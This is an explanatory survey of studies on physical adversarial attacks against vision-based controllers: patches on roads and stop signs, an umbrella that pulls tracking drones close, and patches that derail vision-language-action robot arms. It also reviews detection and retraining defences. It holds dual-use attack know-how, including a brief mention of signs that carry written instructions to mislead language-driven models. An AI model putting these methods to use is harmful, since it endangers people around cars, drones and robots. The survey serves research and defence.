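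The researchers did not lay a patch on a real road because they had no access to a private test track. Their tests support each stage of the attack separately, for versions of OpenPilot from around 2019. Sato and colleagues report that researchers at Tencent had already used white stickers to make a real Tesla follow a false lane, but only where the road had no lane lines of its own.

### Steering error on recorded frames

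Many studies leave out the car's motion. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues altered recorded images from a public driving dataset and measured how much the predicted steering angle changed. The squared error rose by a factor of 69 in the worst case and 2.4 in the median case. In one example, the predicted angle changed from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. The recorded images do not change with the network's steering, so these figures cannot show whether a car would have left its lane or corrected itself on the next frame.

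The extended study by Boloor and colleagues defines both kinds of score. One adds up the absolute differences in steering between the attacked and normal drives. The other measures the distance between the two paths:

path deviation = ‖ positions with the mark − positions without it ‖

Steering errors that alternate between left and right raise the first score but barely affect the second. The Volkswagen tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues showed a similar mismatch.

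Steering error remains a common measure. *UniAda* (2026), which perturbs images from simulated and real city driving, reports steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than those of its closest competitor. *AD²* notes that research on attacks against self-driving cars still rarely uses closed-loop tests.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

In a full driving system, software between the camera and the brakes can compensate for a perception error. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens with altered stop signs. The researchers printed signs from three published attacks and filmed them at distances from 45 to 4 metres. They recorded how often four object detectors missed each sign at each distance, then applied these miss rates in a driving simulator with standard tracking, planning and control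 software.

The signs went undetected in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the attack and detector. The simulated car still stopped every time, whether it was travelling at 40, 48 or 56 km/h.

The attacks worked best at long range, where missing the sign did no harm. At 48 km/h the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and one of the detectors still found its altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracking software also keeps an object in memory when the detector briefly loses it. With the settings used in Apollo, Baidu's driving system, it drops an object only after six consecutive misses. If each frame independently has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance of six misses in a row is about 1 in 1.3 million.

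Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to focus on the distances at which the car has to decide to brake. The table includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign.

| Detector | Frames missed, original attack | Frames missed, redesigned attack | Car failed to stop, original | Car failed to stop, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71% | 88% | 0% | 100% at 40 km/h |
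| YOLO v3 | 53% | 70% | 0% | 40% at 40 km/h, 100% at 48 km/h |
| YOLO v5 | 41% | 62% | 0% | 10% at 40 km/h, 80% at 48 km/h, 100% at 56 km/h |

The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in fewer frames than the original attack on YOLO v2, yet it caused many more failures. A success rate averaged over all distances is therefore a poor predictor of whether the car will stop.

When the car braked more gently, one of the original attacks made it run the sign in 20% of trials with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The simulator also generated each miss independently at random. Real misses probably cluster because consecutive frames look alike, which would make six misses in a row more common than in the simulation.

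Members of the same laboratory, at the University of California, Irvine, later tested altered stop and speed-limit signs on four car models on the market from leading US brands (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They designed the alterations using publicly available detectors, without access to the cars' own software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. But some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular cars.

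The researchers attribute much of the difference to memory. Once these cars have recognised a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack works 90% of the time at each, independently, the sign stays hidden in only 12% of approaches. An attacker who wants the car to detect a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once, because the car then remembers it. Even if the attack has a 10% chance of working at each of 20 moments, again independently, it has an 88% chance of working at least once.

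Ordinary objects can also make the whole system fail. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a search program to rearrange bins, billboards and greenery within road-design guidelines. Some arrangements caused Apollo to make perception errors, such as misidentifying the colour of a traffic light, and it broke 15 of the 24 traffic laws tested.

### Tests on newer driving models

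The networks in the 2019 line attacks controlled the car directly. Many later driving programs instead predict a short path, which separate software follows. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much that software matters. They placed patches in CARLA and ran three complete driving programs from 2021 and 2022 (TCP, NEAT and Rails) without changing the programs' code.

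Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Against TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor a patch optimised without accounting for the simulator's lighting had any effect. Patches designed to steer TCP and NEAT off course failed, even though they changed the path the network predicted. Both programs compare the predicted path with the next GPS point on the route, and if the two differ too much, they steer towards the GPS point. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in TCP, the attack pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT still drove correctly without the rule, probably because its path-following controller smoothed out the error.

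For TCP, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The rule does not protect against attacks that make the car stop unnecessarily, because a stationary car is not heading in the wrong direction. The study covers only two locations, and the patches had artificially even lighting, so it is better evidence of how such safeguards work than of how often they succeed.

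Studies of more recent models report large effects but measure them less directly. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three driving models that describe the scene and recommend an action in words. In CARLA, they put patches on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a highway billboard. The models recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without the patches. On average, the errors lasted six to eight sampled frames in a row, or three to four seconds, long enough to matter at either location. But the study measured recommendations, not collisions or lane departures, and Wong and colleagues showed how far those can differ.

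*Off the Rails* (2026) examines four planners that generate possible paths and choose among them. With a patch in view, one planner, DiffusionDrive, chose paths that came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9% without one. In a detailed test on one drive, a random texture of the same kind did not change collision rates. The benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a planned path without showing the model how the view would change along it, so the model cannot correct the path or make it worse as the car moves.

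Two other recent studies treat driving as a closed loop, but neither uses a fixed mark. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes attacks that make imperceptible changes to the vehicle's sensory input. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tests two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, among vehicles that deliberately behave awkwardly. Both models completed an example route in normal traffic, but their scores fell markedly when the other vehicles were hostile. The effect of a fixed mark on the path the newest models actually drive remains largely unmeasured.

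If a model understands language, an attacker can simply write instructions on a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on models that controlled a drone's emergency landing, a car and an aerial tracker, and on a real robotic vehicle. The signs worked better than earlier kinds of attack. Researchers have also tested patches and misleading objects on robot arms that run on similar models.

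### Drones that follow a person

Many consumer drones can follow a person by camera. A tracking network draws a box around the person in each frame, and the drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this rule with a patterned umbrella. When the person opens it towards the drone, the tracker locks on to a small part of the pattern. The box shrinks, as it would if the person were moving away, and the drone flies closer.

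The geometry shows how close it should come. The box's size is inversely proportional to distance, so if the tracker's box covers only a fraction r of the correct height, the drone restores the original size by moving to

new distance = r × old distance

A box at half its proper height brings the drone from 12 metres away to 6 metres, where it stops. The box would have to shrink to one twenty-fourth of its proper height to bring the drone within half a metre. Xie and colleagues therefore also designed patterns that shrink the box further as the drone approaches.

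They first tested these patterns on their own drone, with full knowledge of its tracking network. For safety, a person carried the drone forwards until the box returned to its original size, rather than letting it fly. The two progressive patterns brought it within half a metre in every trial, while none of the ordinary patterns brought it that close. The reported 100% success at bringing the drone within 9 metres is weaker evidence, because trials started between 6 and 12 metres away and the drone was already within 9 metres at the start of some.

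The researchers tested commercial drones in real flights, ten for each model, without knowing how the drones' software worked. Only one of their umbrellas fooled these drones, and it was not one of the progressive designs.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
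| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

A net gun can reach a drone nine metres away, and Xie and colleagues used one to capture a DJI Mini 4 Pro. At half a metre, a person can hit the drone with the umbrella, which is how they brought down a HoverAir X1. They suspect the two smaller drones lack some of the checks built into the Mini 4 Pro. The starting distances could also explain the difference, since a drone that starts 2 metres away comes within half a metre if the box shrinks to a quarter of its proper height.

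Each drone made only ten flights, so eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. But the other umbrellas failed, which suggests that the pattern matters. The DJI Mini 4 Pro's controller display also showed the tracking box shrinking on to part of the umbrella as the drone flew forwards and descended.

In other drone tests, the attacker altered the image stream. Tennessee Tech's *Cyber Attack to Machine Learning Model* describes one such test with a small indoor drone, in which the attacking program learned when a perturbation was worth using. The umbrella requires no access to the image stream, and the person being followed might have good reason to use it, such as stopping a stalker's drone.

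Xie and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing. None of these studies of cars and drones documents such an attack outside research.

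## Robot arms driven by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken task, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Because a VLA controls the arm directly, a pattern in the camera's view can change how the arm moves, whereas some of the driving models attacked with patches and signs only recommended actions in words. Researchers have made patches that reduce one widely used VLA's success rate to zero, but patches made for one model often do much less harm to another.

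### From images and words to movements

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two VLAs, Pi0 and RDT, on a two-armed robot. At each decision, the model receives the instruction, images from one overhead camera and two wrist cameras, and the robot's state, such as its joint angles. It describes each movement with seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it.

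OpenVLA, an open-source model with about 7 billion weights, is the most common target in these studies. Its visual encoder cuts the image into small tiles and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A language encoder turns the words of the instruction into embeddings too. A large language model then combines the image and word embeddings and produces the movement.

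These models are far larger than the controllers in the earlier cases. RDT has 1.2 billion weights, about 700 times as many as the largest perception network in the braking proofs. An arm has to reach, grasp and place an object before time runs out. This task has no equivalent of the distance from a centreline, which a controller can keep small, so researchers let the arm attempt each task many times and count the successes. Most use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The Long tasks have several stages.

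### Several movements from one image

Many VLAs output a sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and carry it out before they use another image. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, outputs eight steps at a time and runs at 20 steps per second, so it uses a new image only every 0.4 seconds. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that long chunks make the arm slower to respond to new information, while short ones can make it jerky because successive plans don't match.

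The arm carries out each chunk of actions without using new camera images to correct its position, so errors add up within the chunk. *SilentDrift* (2026) gives the accumulated error as roughly K · δ, where K is the number of steps and δ is the average error per step. For example, an error of 2 millimetres per step grows to 16 millimetres over eight steps. If the controller removed a fifth of the offset at every step, as the car's controller does in the first section, the error would reach only 8.3 millimetres.

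When the model outputs movements in chunks of eight, one false image determines all eight, but altering any of the seven images before the next chunk has no effect. An attacker who alters individual images therefore has to time the changes to the images the model uses. Timing doesn't matter for an object that stays in view, because it appears in every one of those images.

One remedy is to let the robot adjust how much of each action chunk it executes. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that this raised success by 10.2% under the heaviest blur tested and by the same amount with 60% of the pixels hidden, though neither perturbation was adversarial.

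### A patterned sphere among the objects

Yang and colleagues placed a sphere with a 3-centimetre radius in the robot's workspace and optimised the pattern on its surface to make tasks fail. They scored each pattern at three levels:

- For trajectory planning, they measured how far the gripper strayed from its path without the sphere. Later deviations counted more, because the end of a task usually requires the most precision.
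- For task execution, they counted tasks that succeeded without the sphere and failed with it.
- For action control, they measured ‖v(t+1) − v(t)‖, where v(t) is the direction of movement at step t, as an arrow of length 1. The result is 0 for straight motion and 2 for a complete reversal, so a high average means that the arm shakes.

Task failure had a weight of 0.45 in the total, the path 0.30 and shaking 0.20. The remaining 0.05 went to keeping the pattern smooth enough to print. (As printed, the path term and part of the task term have the wrong sign for a method that minimises the total, so the experiments presumably used corrected versions.)

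The attack needs only the models' outputs. Yang and colleagues moved every colour value in the pattern up or down at random by a small amount c, ran the task, and then ran it again with every change reversed. The estimated slope for colour value i is

[ L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ) ] / (2c · Δᵢ)

where L is the total score, P is the pattern, and Δᵢ is +1 or −1. Two runs thus give an estimate for all 49,152 colour values at once. Each estimate is very noisy because it also includes the effects of all the other changes, but these tend to cancel over many repetitions. The researchers used 500 repetitions for each combination of model and task.

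The tests covered 13 tasks in simulation. The Easy setting has a clean table, and the Hard setting adds unrelated objects and randomizes the lighting and materials. The averages below are recalculated from the individual task results because some of the paper's printed averages are off by up to 2.4 points.

| Model and setting | Success without sphere | Success with sphere | Drop in percentage points | Share of successes lost |
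|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, Easy | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 54% |
| RDT, Hard | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 94% |
| Pi0, Easy | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 52% |
| Pi0, Hard | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 95% |

The headline drop of 31.2% to 39.9% is therefore measured in percentage points. In the Hard setting, the sphere eliminated nearly all the remaining successes.

Yang and colleagues did not test a plain sphere, so they did not directly measure how much of the main attack's effect came from merely adding an object. Ordinary clutter also causes failures. Without any sphere, the Hard setting lowered success by 26 points for RDT and 41 for Pi0, so for Pi0 the clutter and lighting did as much harm as the main attack did on a clean table. A sphere of the same kind, with a pattern optimised only to cause shaking, lowered success by 8 to 12 points. If a plain sphere does no more harm than that, adding an object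 explains less than a third of the main attack's effect.

The sphere did more harm when more cameras could see it. When only one camera could see it, it lowered success by 14 to 19 points. The wrist cameras were more vulnerable than the overhead one, probably because they show the grasp up close.

The researchers 3D-printed the sphere and ran five of the tasks on a physical two-arm robot. Average success fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for Pi0. In every task, for both models, the drop was between 79% and 84% of the drop in simulation. The paper does not give the number of attempts, but this range is surprisingly narrow because even with 100 attempts per condition, chance alone would typically shift each ratio by more than ten points.

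### Patches that disrupt internal representations

An attacker can also corrupt the embeddings that the rest of a VLA depends on. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with a square patch covering about 5% of the image. They needed the encoders' weights, but not the language model's weights or any knowledge of the arm.

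Their method compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Let pᵢ be the embedding of image tile i without the patch, pᵢ′ the embedding of the same tile with it, and wⱼ the embedding of word j. The first goal is to make each pᵢ′ differ from pᵢ. The second is to change how the tiles relate to the instruction, by maximising

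average over i and j of | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(pᵢ′, wⱼ) |

If a tile showing a bowl has a similarity of 0.6 with the word "bowl" and the patch lowers it to 0.1, that pair contributes 0.5. Xu and colleagues weighted the first goal 0.8 and the second 0.2. In OpenVLA, the patch also drew the model's attention, and the words of the instruction became linked mainly to the patch instead of to the arm and the objects.

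For the defence, they retrained only the visual encoder E, using many patches from different stages of the attack. The training minimises

½ ‖E(clean image) − E₀(clean image)‖² + ½ ‖E(patched image) − E₀(clean image)‖²

where E₀ is the original encoder. The first half preserves normal behaviour, and the second teaches the encoder to produce the same embeddings with the patch as without it. The language model needs no retraining because the embeddings it receives should stay nearly the same.

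The table gives OpenVLA's success rates on LIBERO, converted from the published failure rates.

| Suite | Original, no patch | Original, random patch | Original, attack | Defended, no patch | Defended, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% | 65.2% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 60.6% |
| Object | 88.0% | 60.8% | 0.0% | 82.7% | 41.4% |
| Goal | 73.1% | 62.1% | 0.0% | 77.2% | 26.1% |
| Long | 51.9% | 25.1% | 0.0% | 51.0% | 8.8% |

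On average, the defence raised the success rate under attack from zero to 34%, less than half the rate without a patch. It helped least on the Long tasks, where the arm has more chances to go wrong. It nearly eliminated the harm from random patches. Against an older attack called UADA, which uses the full model's weights to maximise errors in the arm's movements, the defended model succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 3% for the original. It is unclear from the paper whether the researchers optimised new patches against the retrained encoder, which would be a harder test.

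### After the patch disappears

Removing an adversarial patch doesn't return the arm to its position before the attack. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how often OpenVLA-OFT could still finish a task after an attack with the patch from Xu and colleagues. They saved the exact state of the simulator at chosen moments, removed the patch, and let the model continue for the remaining time.

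On the Long tasks, the arm still succeeded in 78% of cases if the patch disappeared at the moment it first had a sustained effect on the arm's movements, but in only 36% if it disappeared five chunks, or two seconds, later. With a random patch instead, the arm recovered in 96% of cases.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the size of the errors explained the difference. When they added errors of the same size to the arm's commands in random directions, the arm recovered in 90% of cases. When the errors kept the same random direction throughout an attempt, it recovered in 87%. Persistent errors in one direction therefore did not account for most of the patch's effect, although they can carry a car out of its lane. The experiments don't settle what does, but one possible reason is that the patch's errors depend on the scene and push the arm in directions that matter for the task, while random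 directions often don't matter.

No objects left the workspace. Every failure was a timeout, usually because the arm had reached a position from which the model could not finish in time. A defence therefore has to act quickly. Wu and colleagues retrained a version of the model on positions the attack had caused, choosing those from which the original model could still finish once the patch was gone. With the patch still in view, the retrained version completed 47% of eligible Long tasks when it took over after one chunk, but only 21% when it took over after five.

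### How much access the attacker needs

A manufacturer may keep its robot's final weights secret but derive them from a public model. An attacker can then optimise a patch on the public model, and the patch may also work on the robot. The table compares attacks with different levels of access, using average success rates rounded to whole percentages. All results are from simulation.

| Study | Model under attack | What the attacker uses | No attack | Random patch | Attack |
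|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA | its encoders (white-box) | 75% | 53% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA | public base model (black-box) | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | its encoders (white-box) | 97% | 86% | 35% |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | public base model (black-box) | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pi0 | its encoders (white-box) | 85% | 81% | 54% |
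| Xu and colleagues | Pi0 | public base model (black-box) | 85% | 81% | 76% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | a related OpenVLA model (black-box) | 98% | not reported | 6% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | a related OpenVLA model (black-box) | 97% | not reported | 44% |
| Fu and colleagues | OpenVLA, Spatial suite | its weights (white-box) | 84% | 73% | 0% |
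| Fu and colleagues | UniVLA | OpenVLA's weights (black-box) | 95% | 93% | 26% |
| Fu and colleagues | CronusVLA | OpenVLA's weights (black-box) | 92% | 90% | 79% |
| Yang and colleagues | Pi0, Easy | its outputs (black-box) | 77% | not reported | 37% |
| Yan and colleagues | OpenVLA | its weights, patch on the arm (white-box) | not reported | not reported | 0% |
| Yan and colleagues | OpenVLA | nothing, black and white specks (black-box) | not reported | not reported | 15% |

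Xu and colleagues give the clearest comparison because they vary only the attacker's access. The attack was weaker on all three models when the attacker had no access to the target's encoders. Against Pi0, the transferred patch did little more harm than a random one.

A better method can make up for some of the missing access. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, start from the observation that related models represent images in similar ways. If a linear map approximately converts the attacker's model's embeddings into the target's, then

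change in target ≥ σ · (change in attacker's model) − ε

where σ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any change, and ε allows for the mismatch between the models. A patch that greatly disturbs one model must then also disturb the other. However, if the map flattens even one kind of change to nothing, σ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. In the measurements by Lu and colleagues, one linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's embeddings.

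The attack also seems to work better when the attacker's model was trained on the same tasks as the target. In these tests, the attacker's model had trained on the Long suite. The OpenVLA-OFT model for that suite fell from 94% success to 3%, while the models for the other three suites fell from 98% to an average of 57%. When Lu and colleagues made the patch on a model trained on recordings of real robots, average success under attack was higher, at 40% for the joint model and 62% for the separate ones. They call this the "physical" setting, but they measured these rates in LIBERO, not on a real arm.

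*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between model families. Its patch had a strong effect on some models it was not optimised on and little on others. The 11 such models failed 62% of the time on average, but three of them were other versions of OpenVLA, which failed almost every time. CronusVLA, which combines several frames, failed only 21% of the time, compared with 10% with a random patch.

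An attacker who knows nothing about the model can still make it fail often by altering the whole image. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, found that OpenVLA's success rate was 15% with black and white specks scattered over the image, compared with 24% with a white-box patch disguised as an object. They ran only five attempts per task, so the difference is uncertain. An attacker also needs access to the camera feed to add the specks, but not to use a printed patch.

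### Attackers who see only the start of a task

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sees only the first frames of the task. "Partially observable" refers to this limit, and the patch itself remains fully visible. The attacker still needs internal information from the target model, such as its attention maps, which show the parts of the image that matter most for the instruction. The method places the patch on those parts, then optimises it to shift attention away from the objects named in the instruction and bend the arm's path.

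OpenVLA's average success rate was 41% when the patch was made from ten frames and 19% when it was made from 30. Using 40 frames gave about the same result as using 30. Ten frames were too few on the Spatial suite, where the arm failed in 33% of attempts, about as often as it did with a random patch in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

Computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. At the simulator's 20 steps per second, even the longest task lasts only 26 seconds, so this attacker would need to have watched an earlier attempt at the same task.

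Wang and colleagues also tested a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, on a real arm controlled by OpenVLA. Over 50 attempts per condition, success fell from 72% to 12% when the arm had to put a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% when it had to move a toy tiger between bowls. These drops are far too large to be due to chance, but the researchers did not report a comparison with a blank or randomly patterned sheet.

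### Patches that resemble a robot arm

Many optimised patches look like parts of a robot arm, even though the earlier attacks did not optimise for this resemblance. Xu and colleagues suspect that the visual encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance because it takes up much of nearly every training image. Fu and colleagues argue that a VLA has to locate its own arm before it can plan a movement, so a patch that it identifies as the arm makes it plan from the wrong starting position, much as a false-state image misleads a pendulum controller. Their attack deliberately weakens the embeddings of the real arm and makes those of the patch more arm-like.

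They tested the idea by pasting a plain picture of an arm into the image. OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial suite rose to 66%, compared with 27% for random noise. But UniVLA and CronusVLA failed only about 10% of the time with the same picture, so looking like an arm is not enough to fool every model.

A patch doesn't need to look like a robot arm to transfer. Lu and colleagues found that arm-like patches from older attacks transferred poorly, while their own patch, which doesn't resemble an arm, transferred well. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) found strong robot-like features where the patch was, but also changes across the rest of the image. Its proposed defence checks the image against the arm's joint sensors, which a patch cannot alter.

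### No map of failures from generated images

These attack studies rely on simulators, recorded images and real trials. None uses a generative model of the arm's camera view to map where failures occur. RDT contains a diffusion model, but it generates movements, not images. Other researchers use world models, which predict what the camera will show next, to flag an arm's failures as they happen.

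The grid method from the taxiing proof would not extend to a robot arm. At the same resolution, seven joint angles would give about 560 trillion cells instead of 16,384, before counting the positions of any objects. Falsification only searches for failures and doesn't have to cover every cell, so a generative model could still help by producing varied, realistic scenes to search.

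## Detection, retraining and certified bounds as defences

Engineers can defend an image-based controller by flagging suspicious images, retraining the network on images that made it fail, or proving a limit on how far an attacker can shift its output. Researchers often score these defences one image at a time, but a better score does not always make the machine safer. A defence can also cause harm, for example by making a car brake for no reason.

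### An autoencoder that checks a braking car's images

Before working on the braking proofs, Feiyang Cai studied a similar car in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020). The simulated car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away and should stop 1 to 3 metres short of it. The attack uses the fast gradient sign method with a step of 0.02 to push the estimated distance towards 100 metres. In the example run, the estimate became almost 20 metres too long, so the car braked too late and hit the vehicle.

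The detector is a variational autoencoder that shares layers with the distance estimator, and its code for an image depends on the estimated distance. If an attack makes a vehicle 40 metres away seem 60 metres away, the decoder draws the vehicle too small, and the reconstruction no longer matches the image. An attack that distorts the distance estimate therefore tends to be detectable from this mismatch.

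1. Draw N random codes for the image x, decode them, and compute each reconstruction's error, ‖x − x̂‖².
2. Turn each error into a p-value, the share of normal images set aside earlier whose error was at least as large.
3. Combine the p-values into one number, M = ∫₀¹ Π q · pᵢ^(q−1) dq, which is large only when many of them are small.
4. Update a running total, S ← max(0, S + log M − c), and raise an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

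One tested version used N = 10, c = 12 and a threshold of 80. If all ten p-values are 0.5, log M is about −1.6 and the total stays at zero. If all ten are 0.001, log M is about 38, so each frame adds about 26 (38 − 12) and the total passes 80 on the fourth frame.

In 100 normal and 100 attacked runs, the detector raised no false alarms and missed no attacks at any of six settings. The average detection delay ranged from one to nine frames, or 0.05 to 0.45 seconds. The example run without an attack lasted seven seconds, and 100 runs of that length amount to about 12 minutes of driving. That is too short to rule out false alarms that would make the car brake hard every 15 minutes.

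The simulation stopped at the alarm, so the study does not show whether the car would have avoided the collision. A rough calculation suggests that it could have, assuming that the car slows steadily until the attack and can brake as hard as the car in the later proofs. The latest attacks began three seconds into the run, when the car would be about 34 metres from the obstacle and moving at 15.6 metres per second. It would travel 7 metres during a nine-frame delay and another 15 under full braking, stopping about 12 metres from the obstacle.

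The time between frames limits how many reconstructions the detector can use. On the researchers' computer, 10 reconstructions took 38 milliseconds and 20 took 76, but a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds.

The attacks in this test were not designed to evade the detector, and Cai, Li and Koutsoukos left such attacks for later work. The detector would miss a genuine image of a vehicle 100 metres away, shown when the real vehicle is close, because the estimator reads that image correctly and the decoder reproduces it well. It would also miss a frozen picture, because it never compares one frame with the next. The SHIFT attack on game-playing agents goes further by adjusting its false frames to keep an autoencoder's reconstruction error low.

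### A world model that watches a two-armed robot

A detector that also considers motion can catch some of these attacks. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model on successful runs of a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. The model predicts the next compressed image from recent gripper-camera images, joint readings and motor commands, giving a mean and a standard deviation for every number in that image. The alarm score is the average standard deviation, which is low in familiar situations and high in unfamiliar ones.

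Ward and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses the highest scores from a few normal runs. If the threshold is the largest score in n normal runs, a new normal run exceeds it with probability at most 1/(n + 1), as long as conditions have not changed. With the seven runs available, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is one in eight (12.5%), and the measured rate was 12.1%.

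| Alarm score | Failures flagged | Normal runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| World model's prediction error | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 45.8% | 80.6% |

An autoencoder that uses only its reconstruction error on the current state missed more than half the failures, most of which were dropped cables. A robot with a dropped cable may look ordinary in any one image. In an example from Ward and colleagues, the world model's uncertainty rose before the cable fell, which would give a robot time to react.

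The test had only nine failed runs and no attacker, and a technician steered the robot remotely instead of a neural controller. Stopping one normal run in eight would also be expensive in a data centre, and Ward and colleagues warn that harmless changes, such as a new background colour, may set off the alarm. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a larger test of this kind of detector on learned controllers, with 320 failed and 80 successful runs. It sets thresholds from 19 successful runs per task, which lowers the guaranteed false-alarm rate to one in 20.

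An attacker can still get past the uncertainty score, because it measures how familiar the recent readings are and does not check the prediction against the next image. A complete recording of an earlier successful run, with images, joint readings and commands, would look familiar throughout. An attacker who replaces only the images runs a greater risk of detection, because the images may no longer fit the joint readings. Comparing predictions with new readings can also fail if the false readings follow the machine's own motion, as in the attacks Khazraei and colleagues analysed.

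### Finding the states from which a controller fails

Retraining needs examples of failure, and random simulation finds them slowly. Chakraborty and Bansal found the failures of their taxiing controller, including the one caused by the runway marking, by working backwards from the edge of the runway. They give each state s a value V(s), the smallest distance from the edge that the aircraft will reach if it starts there. The value is negative if the aircraft leaves the runway. In discrete steps, the rule is

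V(s) = min( l(s), V(next state) )

where l(s) is the current distance from the edge. Suppose that the controller takes the aircraft from 2 metres inside the edge to 1 metre inside it, and then 0.2 metres past it. The last state has a value of −0.2, and so do the two before it.

The calculation requires the controller's command only at grid points, so the simulator renders one image per point, about a million images. This took 6.5 hours. Simulating a full path from every point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, because each path requires a new image at every step. The method finds failures but does not prove safety, because the aircraft also passes between grid points.

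Chakraborty and Bansal also applied the method to a wheeled robot that navigates offices by camera. The robot tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow, ignored a glass door and steered into a particular wall. When they changed that wall's colour to match another wall, the network planned a path around it.

### Retraining, or slowing down

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, then used such failures to improve the taxiing controller. They collected images from unsafe states on one runway, labelled them with the true position and heading, and trained the network further on these and its original images. The unsafe set shrank by 20%. On a second runway, the average estimation error fell by 10%, but the retrained controller failed from some states that the original had handled. It also failed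 where another runway joined from the right, which none of the added images showed.

The other defence leaves the controller unchanged and adds an image classifier trained to recognise views from unsafe states. Each alarm slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second. This reduced the unsafe share of the state space from 25.75% to 14.83%, a relative drop of 42%. However, the analysis covers only the next ten seconds, so an aircraft heading slowly for the edge counts as safe if it does not reach it in that time.

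The classifier's false alarms depend heavily on the airport. In evening light, which was absent from its training images, it recognised at least 98% of unsafe views at all five airports. At San Francisco, one of two airports it was not trained on, nearly 30% of all test images were safe views that it flagged as unsafe, so an aircraft there would often slow down or stop unnecessarily.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried labelling images by the network's estimation error. Some states with large errors were harmless because the aircraft recovered, while others with small errors led it off the runway. A detector trained on those labels would stop the aircraft unnecessarily in some states and miss failures in others.

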